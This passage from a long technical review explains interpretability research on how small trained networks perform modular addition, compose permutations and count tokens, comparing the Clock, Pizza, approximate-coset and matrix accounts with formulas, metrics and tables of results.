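| Pizza: angle after doubling | 30° | none |
| Pizza: answer | 1 | none |

For 10 + 3, doubling the angle exactly gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The version with absolute values gives about 27°, which is still closer to 1 o'clock than to any other hour.

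### How several circles repair the Pizza

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so every answer gets a logit of zero. The other opposite pairs have the same midpoint, even though their sums differ. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite at one frequency may not be opposite at another. On a 12-hour clock they can't fix the failure completely, because the Pizza formula leaves 2 and 8 tied as answers to 10 + 4 however many frequencies the network uses. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and several circles can separate all the answers.

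Model A's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 30 + 4 = 34, the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the frequency-17 circle, so the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ is only 0.03. At frequencies 3 and 44 it is 0.53 and 0.34. With the frequency-17 circle alone, the formula scores 34 less than 0.001 above the highest-scoring wrong answer. If we add all three circles with equal weight, 34 gets 0.90 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 14 and 54, get 0.82.

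Zhong and colleagues tested this with a method they call circle isolation, which keeps only the part of the embedding that forms a particular circle. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles its accuracy was much higher, although the paper gives two different figures, 91.4% and 99.7%. Model B got every sum right with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

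Model A's embedding also contained three smaller circles, each paired with a main circle. Numbers that were nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its partner. The model got 16.7% of the sums right using only the partner circles and 100% using all six. The partners may matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 passes through the data, removing a similar circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network first learns the partner circles to compensate for the Pizza's weaknesses, and that weight decay later makes them less important.

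### Evidence that the two models differ

Zhong and colleagues used two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. For each input, the gradient is the direction in which changing its embedding raises the logit fastest. The metric is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

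where $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for answer $c$, $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings, and $S$ is a random set of 100 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

In the Pizza, the network first adds the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect and the metric is 100%. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on $b$, and vice versa. The similarity between the gradients is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

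Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score rules out the Clock, but it is weak evidence for the Pizza in particular. Constant attention adds the embeddings, so the score would be high for almost any algorithm the network used afterwards. It falls slightly short of 100% because the residual stream also carries the second number's embedding by itself. Model B's score is well above the zero we would expect from a pure Clock, which suggests that the Clock formula describes Model B only approximately.

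Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs. It groups the pairs by their difference $d = a-b$, finds the standard deviation of the correct logits in each group, and divides the average by the standard deviation over all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \mathrm{std}(\text{correct logits with } a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all correct logits})}.$$

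In the Pizza, the correct logit is $|\cos(wd/2)|$, which depends only on the difference $d$ between the two inputs, so $q$ is 0. Model A had a $q$ of 0.17 and Model B had 0.85.

A high distance irrelevance is harder to interpret, because it shows that the Pizza's pattern is missing but not that a Clock is present. In a perfect Clock, every correct logit is 1, so the correct logits do not vary and the metric is undefined. Model B's 0.85 therefore reflects variation that the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues found that this variation followed $a+b$ after circle isolation, and they suggest that the final step of the algorithm is imprecise.

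They also compared both formulas with all of Model A's logits, one isolated circle at a time.

| Frequency of the circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas both contain $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so each partly fits data from the other. The Clock's 75% therefore does not mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other explained 0.81 of their variance. This figure follows from the formulas, because over all distances $|\cos|$ averages $2/\pi$ and its square averages $1/2$, and $(2/\pi)^2$ divided by $1/2$ is about 0.81. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock formula is therefore too high for a pure Pizza, but it does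 not rule out a mixture.

A stricter test measures how much the fit improves when the Pizza formula is added to the Clock formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports an improvement of 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, but no more than 0.0012 for any of the trained networks in the paper. Those networks also had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, so both tests are evidence against their using the Pizza.

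Zhong and colleagues traced the Pizza in the weights of one further network. This network had no attention, and it added the embeddings and passed the sum through two ReLU layers. Most hidden units served only one circle. For one circle, 44 units together produced approximately $8\cos(2t+2)$, where $t$ is the direction of the summed embeddings. This is the doubling step, apart from a fixed rotation and scale. The second ReLU was unnecessary, since accuracy stayed at 100% without it. These results are more direct evidence about the steps than any pattern in the logits, but they come from a single network.

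### From Pizza to Clock

To see what lies between the two models, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, $\alpha$. If $M$ is the network's table of attention weights and $J$ is a table filled with ones, the network uses

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J.$$

Attention is constant when the attention rate $\alpha$ is 0, as in Model A, and fully learned when $\alpha$ is 1, as in Model B. The researchers trained many networks with randomly chosen attention rates, first at width 128 (the number of dimensions in the residual stream) and then at widths from 32 to 512.

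Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates were mostly Pizzas and those with high rates were mostly Clocks, and the change between them was fairly sharp. In wider networks, it came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors become. They extrapolated from this pattern and trained networks of width 1,024 with fully learned attention. After several tries, they found one that met their definition of a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%.

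That wide network matters because training produced a Pizza even though attention could have multiplied the inputs. At an attention rate of zero, the attention layer cannot multiply, so the absence of Clocks there reflects what the architecture can do more than what training tends to find. The shift also appeared in networks with a smoother function in place of the ReLU, separate embeddings for the two inputs, or an equals sign added to the input.

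Some networks had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The balance can also change during training. In one network with fully learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

The networks were trained on the same task with the same procedure, and all were accurate, but their internal computation changed with the architecture. If the Clock were the reference program, a correct description of Model A would be judged incorrect, as in the sorting example.

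### Networks without circles

The comparison between Clocks and Pizzas covers only a minority of the accurate networks. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in 34.31% of their one-layer transformers. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Other embeddings included lines and looping three-dimensional curves, and they left the study of the algorithms that use these embeddings to future work.

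These percentages depend on a strict cut-off, since a network counts as circular only if its circularity score is at least 99.5%. The score is the average of how closely each of the first four principal components of the embedding follows a single wave. If three components followed their waves perfectly and the fourth matched at 97%, the network would score 99.25% and count as non-circular. Some of the excluded networks may therefore use circles for part of the computation.

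Even so, the figures don't fit well with the common impression that networks reliably learn circles for modular addition. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), for example, calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of the task, and cites Zhong and colleagues among the examples.

*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) explains how one non-circular solution works. Its networks added modulo 17, with constant attention and two-dimensional embeddings. Some arranged the numbers in a circle, and their pair sums fell along lines through the centre, as in the Pizza. Others arranged the numbers in a regularly spaced grid, where pairs with the same answer land in the same clusters, so the next layer only has to learn which answer belongs to each cluster.

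The simplest grid would be a single row with the numbers in order. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 would both be at position 8, but 16 + 9 would be at position 25, so the network would have to learn that both positions mean 8. This is close to the program a person might write, which would subtract 17 from 25 to get 8.

Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four levels of weight decay. Circles formed in 0, 1, 12 and 18 networks, from the lowest level to the highest. We can't use these counts to estimate how common grids are among accurate networks, because most of the networks were not accurate. Average accuracy on new pairs was 60% to 77% for the networks that formed circles, depending on weight decay, and 18% to 52% for the others.

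### What the two metrics assume

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance let Zhong and colleagues sort hundreds of networks without examining each one by hand. To do this, they had to define the Pizza by its effect on the logits. They explicitly treat the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ as the algorithm's defining feature, rather than the circuit that computes it, because a version of this factor appears whenever a network combines the waves for $a$ and $b$ linearly and treats the two inputs alike.

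But different steps can produce the same scores. Instead of doubling the midpoint's angle, a network could compare the midpoint directly with the line for each answer. The logit for $c$ would then be

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\left|\cos\frac{w(a+b-c)}{2}\right|.$$

Zhong and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is uncommon in trained networks. For the correct answer, the second factor is 1, so the logits match those of the ordinary Pizza and distance irrelevance is 0 for both. Gradient symmetricity is 100% for both, because both methods start by adding the embeddings. The methods differ only in their logits for wrong answers, so the two metrics identify a family of algorithms rather than a single one.

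Zhong and colleagues also trained a network without attention that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, as for a Clock, although it had no attention to do the multiplication. When they isolated the network's circles, the logits resembled a Clock's but were not the same. They did not work out the algorithm.

Whether a network counts as a Pizza or a Clock also depends on the cut-off. The paper describes 0.4 as the usual boundary for distance irrelevance, but uses 0.6 when it draws the line on its plots, so a network that scores 0.5 could be either. The score also can't distinguish a hybrid of separate Clock and Pizza circles from a network in which every circle does something in between, because it describes the whole network. Isolating each circle could help to tell them apart.

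In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained new networks modulo 59 and calculated gradient symmetricity from all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers instead of a sample of 100. The scores for constant and learned attention overlapped on both metrics. Some overlap is expected if learned attention can also produce a Pizza, as it did in the network of width 1,024. Overlap would also occur if the Clock and the Pizza were the ends of a continuous range. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues this.

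## Second analyses of the same networks: one algorithm or several

Zhong and colleagues concluded that changing the attention layer changes the algorithm a network learns. Two overlapping groups of researchers rejected that conclusion in papers from 2025. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the Clock, the Pizza and plain MLPs as versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared the internal geometry of the two kinds of transformer and found it almost the same. The disagreement is partly about what the networks do and partly about how coarsely to describe it. An older dispute over networks that combine permutations involves the same two questions.

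### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. It lets us replace one large sum with two small ones.

Suppose we want to compute 50 + 51 modulo 91. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3. They leave remainders of 11 and 12 when divided by 13, which add up to 23, or 10 after we subtract 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Calculating directly gives the same answer, since 101 − 91 = 10.

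Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset. If the remainder is 3 when the answer is divided by 7, the answer must be 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. A remainder of 10 when it is divided by 13 limits it to 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is in both cosets.

A wave can represent a remainder. With a modulus of 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and all the other numbers in the coset that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

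### Approximate cosets

The exact theorem does not help with the moduli from the earlier experiments, 59 and 113, because they are prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues began by training networks on composite moduli, expecting the networks to learn the exact theorem. The networks favoured frequencies that divide the modulus, but often learned only one of these, alongside others that do not divide it. Neurons with either type of frequency behaved in much the same way, so the researchers loosened the definition of a coset to cover both.

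The difference is small when two moduli are close together. A wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers if the modulus is 66. If the modulus is 67, it almost repeats:

| Number | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with modulus 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave with modulus 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.930 |

An approximate coset is the set of numbers we reach by starting at one number and taking some of these steps in either direction. In the second row, the wave stays positive for 16 steps each way, so it is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers.

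McCracken and colleagues model each neuron in the first layer as a "simple neuron", with one frequency $f$ and two phases, $s_A$ and $s_B$. If $n$ is the modulus and $w = 2\pi f/n$, the neuron's value before the ReLU is

$$\cos(w(a-s_A)) + \cos(w(b-s_B)),$$

and its output weight for the answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w(c-s_A-s_B))$. On a 12-hour clock, take a neuron with frequency 1 and phases 10 and 3. Its value is highest for 10 + 3, and it raises the logit for 1 more than any other. For 11 + 2, which has the same answer, its value is still 1.73 out of a possible 2. For 4 + 9 the value is −2, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Other neurons with the same frequency and different phases cover the remaining inputs.

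The proposed procedure chooses a few frequencies at random. For each, it sets the phases of a group of neurons so that they respond on different approximate cosets containing the answer. The output layer then adds the contributions from all the frequencies, as in the Clock.

McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a general strategy that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. One programmer may implement it with a queue and another with a linked list. McCracken and colleagues think the Clock and the Pizza differ in a similar way.

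### How many frequencies a network needs

In the simplest model of the output, each of $m$ frequencies adds a wave of equal height to the logits, so the correct answer scores $m$. McCracken and colleagues derive a condition on how many random frequencies are enough to keep every wrong answer at least $\delta m$ below it, with a probability of at least $\rho$:

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

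For $n = 59$, a probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.2, the right-hand side is 6.48, so seven frequencies are enough. The correct answer would then score 7 and every wrong answer less than 5.6. Earlier studies found three to seven frequencies in networks with trainable embeddings.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on the chosen margin. A margin of 0.5 would raise the number of frequencies from 7 to 14, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which values best describe a real network. Their proof also replaces each cosine with a parabola, an approximation they describe as quite bad away from the peak. The condition gives only a sufficient number of random frequencies, so a network that solves the task with three doesn't contradict it.

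The growth rate is a better test. The number of frequencies should increase with the logarithm of the modulus, so a modulus of 4,999 would need only 12 frequencies at the same margin and probability. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers on moduli up to 4,013 and MLPs on moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts closely.

They also found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, learning about $n/2$ frequencies, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number sharply, and the researchers say they don't know why.

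*Beyond Neural Collapse* describes an MLP at the other extreme, trained with a modulus of 97, whose embeddings and output weights both lay on a single circle. McCracken and colleagues expect such solutions to be rare because one frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. In their experiments, these solutions appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings.

### Waves in the first layer

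The template depends on neurons being waves. To test this, McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons' values, replaced the originals with the fitted waves and measured accuracy again. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and a combination passed only if all ten kept 100% accuracy.

MLPs passed in a wide range of settings, even when every neuron in every layer was replaced by waves in $a$ and $b$ separately. In transformers, this replacement worked only for the first MLP layer, and later layers also needed waves in the sum $a + b$.

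This finding about the networks would matter even to someone who rejected the template. In a pure Clock, attention multiplies the two inputs' coordinates, so the first MLP layer should receive waves in $a + b$. If most neurons there are sums of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, most of the multiplication must happen later, in the ReLU. The Pizza also uses the ReLU for its non-linear computation.

The same paper offers an explanation for the many accurate networks that Zhong and colleagues classed as non-circular. Zhong and colleagues had plotted the embedding along pairs of principal components. McCracken and colleagues found that the two components in a circular plot came from the same frequency, while those in a looping plot came from different frequencies. A network can therefore contain several circles even when the plots show none. This would explain the loops, but not the networks in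 which Muşat found the numbers laid out in a grid.

### A disc, a torus or a circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. If a group has 40 neurons, each input pair gives 40 values, which are the coordinates of a point. With a modulus of 59, there are 3,481 points, and together they form a shape.

The shape depends on the neurons' phases. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs on the circle, and a neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both, its value is

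$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of the summed embeddings, from which the Pizza algorithm starts. The points fill a flat disc, however many neurons the group contains. If the two phases are independent, the neurons preserve both angles separately, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock would produce a circle, because the values would depend only on $a + b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a circle cannot arise if the neurons are simple and their phases follow either of these patterns.

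The analysis began with four networks, including Model A and Model B from the original study. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group examined, and the points formed a disc. The points also formed a disc in an MLP that adds the two embeddings, but in an MLP that receives them side by side they formed a torus, with the variation spread evenly over four dimensions.

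To check this on more networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and the cavities it encloses. A disc has one piece and no holes, so its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0). A circle has (1, 1, 0) and a torus has (1, 2, 1). In 100 networks of each architecture at each depth from one to three layers, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, and discs or circles after that. The method can miss a small hole, so some of the later discs may have been rings. Every such disc they checked by hand turned out to be a ring.

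### How similar is "nearly the same"?

For a larger comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the input pair at which each neuron was most active. A neuron with equal phases is most active where the two inputs are equal. The researchers compared architectures using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The total is 703 networks from four architectures in the main text, but 703 networks per architecture in the appendix.

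| Comparison | MMD for the point of highest activity | MMD for the centre of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and the MLP that adds embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Learned attention and the MLP that adds embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and the MLP with embeddings side by side | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Learned attention and the MLP with embeddings side by side | 0.172 | 0.195 |

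The two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to either MLP, but every difference in the table is statistically significant, including the smallest (p = 0.0084). The comparison covers only where neurons in the first MLP layer peak, so it can't establish that the networks compute everything else in the same way.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two metrics. The MLP that adds embeddings and the MLP that places them side by side were at opposite extremes, which suggested to them that the metrics mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. Networks with learned attention covered a wide range in between. They write that the two kinds of transformer differ little on these metrics, but their table gives an MMD of 0.208 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, and they label the latter a "very strong difference".

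The same appendix concludes that the transformers are far from vector addition, although the paper's main result is that their first layers form the disc that vector addition produces. This may be because MMD measures how easily two sets of scores can be told apart, which can be easy even when the scores are close. A network that adds its embeddings directly always has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 100%, so a network that scores 99.4%, as Model A did, differs from it consistently but only slightly.

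One of the original results is still hard to reconcile with a shared algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, Model A failed at certain distances between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Two identical discs should produce the same pattern of failures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the spread among learned-attention networks partly to how well their frequencies complement each other, but complementary frequencies can't explain a result with a single frequency. Their other explanation, that some neurons peak away from equal inputs, might explain it. They also report that a few neurons in these networks contain a wave in $a + b$ as well as the separate waves, and they describe learned attention as a weak non-linearity.

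The second analysis is therefore good evidence that a pure Clock does not describe the first MLP layer of these networks, but it is not good evidence that learned attention makes no difference.

### How neurons come to be waves

Work from 2026 has focused on why training produces these waves. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights of a two-layer network determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. This fits the template's assumption that the frequencies are random.

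*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes networks that add pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. This is equivalent to addition modulo 15 by the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each neuron had a single frequency, and its output phase matched the sum of its two input phases, as in a simple neuron. The paper describes the input phases as independent, which would give a torus in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' scheme.

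The pattern has limits. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes a network with only one neuron that does not settle on a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues also saw secondary frequencies in narrow networks, but these frequencies faded as the networks became wider.

A single matching neuron is weak evidence for a whole mechanism. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network learned arithmetic with variables, and one of its neurons almost perfectly matched a wave of frequency 11 in a known construction for modular addition. The paper takes this as a sign that the network implements the same circuit, but the Clock and Pizza algorithms both use waves of this kind.

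### Three readings of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, where combining two means carrying out one after the other. Three teams studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine these rearrangements, and each described the mechanism differently.

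Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses matrices. In a representation of a group, every element has a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and computes each answer's logit as

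$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix of an element, $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has a trace of $2\cos\theta$, so the logit becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock's.

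Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are 1 and −1. They concluded that the neurons test for coset membership.

One such test is whether card 1 ends up in position 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves card 1 to position $j$, and the second moves the card in position $k$ to position 5. Card 1 reaches position 5 only if $j$ equals $k$. The network can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the value for $k$ from the value for $j$. The result is zero only if the positions match. If $j$ is 3 and $k$ is 2, the result is 0 − 2 = −2, so the card ends up somewhere else. The ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. There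 are 25 such tests, one for each card and position, and together they identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on the equivalent task with six cards, more than 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on the cosets of a subgroup, and most had almost constant values on each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. The researchers then altered the $S_5$ networks in ways that the coset account makes predictions about:

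| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' values | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last row was Stander and colleagues' most distinctive evidence. An absolute value is a better test of whether a number is zero, so the network should improve with one if the coset account is correct. They saw no reason to expect this improvement if the network was multiplying matrices.

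They also pointed out that counting shared cosets makes the logits follow the trace formula, the same pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had found and that had counted as evidence for matrices. For the standard four-dimensional matrices of $S_5$, the trace is the number of cards that $ab$ and a candidate answer $c$ put in the same position, minus 1. The trace is 4 for the correct answer, which matches on all five cards, and 2 for an answer with two cards swapped, which matches on three. The logits therefore can't show whether the network multiplied matrices or counted matching cards.

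### Why neither account was enough

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had described precisely how the neurons work together.

Their own account starts from the fact that the standard matrices of $S_5$ rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the group rearranges five cards. If a neuron measures one of these vectors along a fixed direction, its value comes from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues proposed. That value depends only on where one card goes, so it is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors.

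Researchers had been puzzled that networks learn the standard four-dimensional irreducible representation of $S_5$ much more often than the other one, which is related to it by a change of sign. This account explains the difference by the size of the smallest suitable set, which has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the representations of $S_5$, the order of how often networks learn them matches the size of these sets, not the dimension of the matrices.

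Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A bound of 0% is useless because accuracy can't be negative. For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the coset explanation gave 0% every time. The new explanation gave at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. It gave 0% for about half of the networks, and many of these departed from the proposed circuit, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks.

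Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation, because the fault may lie in how they turned the explanation into a proof. They criticize the earlier interventions more directly. When they made the same changes to a network for which the coset explanation could not be correct, the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests therefore only weakly supports an explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

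McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset results to conjecture that networks learn cosets or approximate cosets for every group. Their own experiments cover modular addition, and they list the groups between modular addition and permutations as untested. The conjecture is less informative than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues found that knowing that neurons respond to cosets was not enough to guarantee any accuracy.

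### The same algorithm at which level?

Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix and coset algorithms can't be equivalent. A group can have many more subgroups than irreducible representations. For example, $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Some circuits built on the same kind of subgroup behaved identically but used different representations in different training runs. Both accounts can describe the same neurons, but these circuits would be two mechanisms under the matrix account and one under the coset account.

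The dispute over modular addition has the same structure. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the steps a network performs at each frequency. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and an appendix places their template at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem and its ideal solution. The Clock and the Pizza differ at Marr's algorithmic level, in their intermediate values. Two networks can therefore share the template but perform different sequences of steps.

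The template specifies where a wave should peak but not how strong it should be. Suppose that, in an interchange intervention on a network with a modulus of 59, we give the part that handles frequency 17 the values it has for 30 + 4. In an ideal Clock, this adds a full-strength wave that peaks at 34. In an ideal Pizza, the wave has only 0.03 of that strength, because 30 and 4 are almost opposite each other on the circle for that frequency. The template therefore can't predict whether this intervention will change the network's answer.

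The strength of one wave on one input matters little for estimating how many frequencies a network needs, but it is essential for predicting which sums will fail when a circle is missing. There may also be no sharp boundary between the algorithms, because Zhong and colleagues could move from constant to fully learned attention in steps as small as they liked. Either no small step changes the algorithm, in which case the networks at both ends use the same one, or some step does, and its position depends on a cut-off that a researcher has to choose.

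### What the template rules out

Parts of this template would fit almost anything, which could make it useless even though it fits every network. As the paper defines it, an approximate coset can be as small as three numbers or can include every number. The paper's central theorem is that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but according to its own appendix, this is true of every wave. The theorem therefore gives us no evidence about a network beyond the fact that its neurons are waves.

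McCracken and colleagues respond that the proof depends on the wave assumption, which is why they devoted most of the paper to testing it. They say the proof is simple because the definition it uses reflects what neurons learn. This defence is reasonable, because the assumption could have been false. A network could add correctly without waves by placing the numbers in a row and subtracting 59 from large totals, or by memorising a table of answers.

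Counting frequencies also tests the template, because their number should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding don't meet this condition. The paper limits its prediction to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, so the approximate theorem is not universal even among networks whose neurons are waves.

The results on permutations show a drawback of choosing a broad description. All of the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties reported by the two earlier teams, but these properties did not yield a useful bound on accuracy for any of them. The more detailed account fit only about half of the networks, but for most of those it came close to proving their true accuracy.

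## Counting, sorting and tracking swaps: trained networks beside the human program

Researchers arrived at the Clock, the Pizza and the coset account by studying trained networks. For counting, sorting and tracking swaps, they can instead write a program first and then check whether a trained network follows it. How well the program fits the network depends on the task and, for counting, on design details as small as one extra token.

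### Two ways to count

In the histogram task, a network replaces each token with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. The input A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. A RASP program for this takes two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

The RASP program for counting compares each token with every token in the sequence and counts the matches. Weiss and colleagues showed that this needs only one layer and one attention head. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on the task and described two strategies for solving it. Relation-based counting resembles the RASP program because the attention head compares the tokens. In inventory-based counting, attention only adds the tokens together, and the MLP stores an entry for each token in the vocabulary and uses it to pick out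 the right total.

In this example, the sequence is B, A, B and the vocabulary has three letters, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). For relation-based counting, the network also has a beginning-of-sequence token, (1, 1, 1). The head gives a weight of 1 to this token and to each letter that matches the one at the current position, and 0 to the other letters. This version omits the softmax, so the weights don't have to add up to one. The residual stream then adds the current position's letter, and a single neuron sums the coordinates and subtracts 4.

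In inventory-based counting, attention computes the plain average of the three letters, which is the same at every position. The residual stream then adds the position's own letter. Each of three neurons takes one coordinate, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Multiplying the remaining value by the sequence length gives the count.

| | At a B | At the A |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-based: output of attention | (1, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
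| Relation-based: with the position's own letter | (1, 4, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Relation-based: count | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Inventory-based: output of attention | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0) |
| Inventory-based: with the position's own letter | (1/3, 5/3, 0) | (4/3, 2/3, 0) |
| Inventory-based: the three neurons | 0, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Inventory-based: count | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

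Relation-based counting compares and then adds, while inventory-based counting does the reverse. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose we replace the attention output at the A with the attention output at a B. The relation-based network now has (1, 3, 1) + (1, 0, 0) = (2, 3, 1), which sums to 6, so it outputs a count of 2 for A. The inventory-based network still outputs 1, because its attention output was already the same at both positions.

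### Which networks can use which strategy

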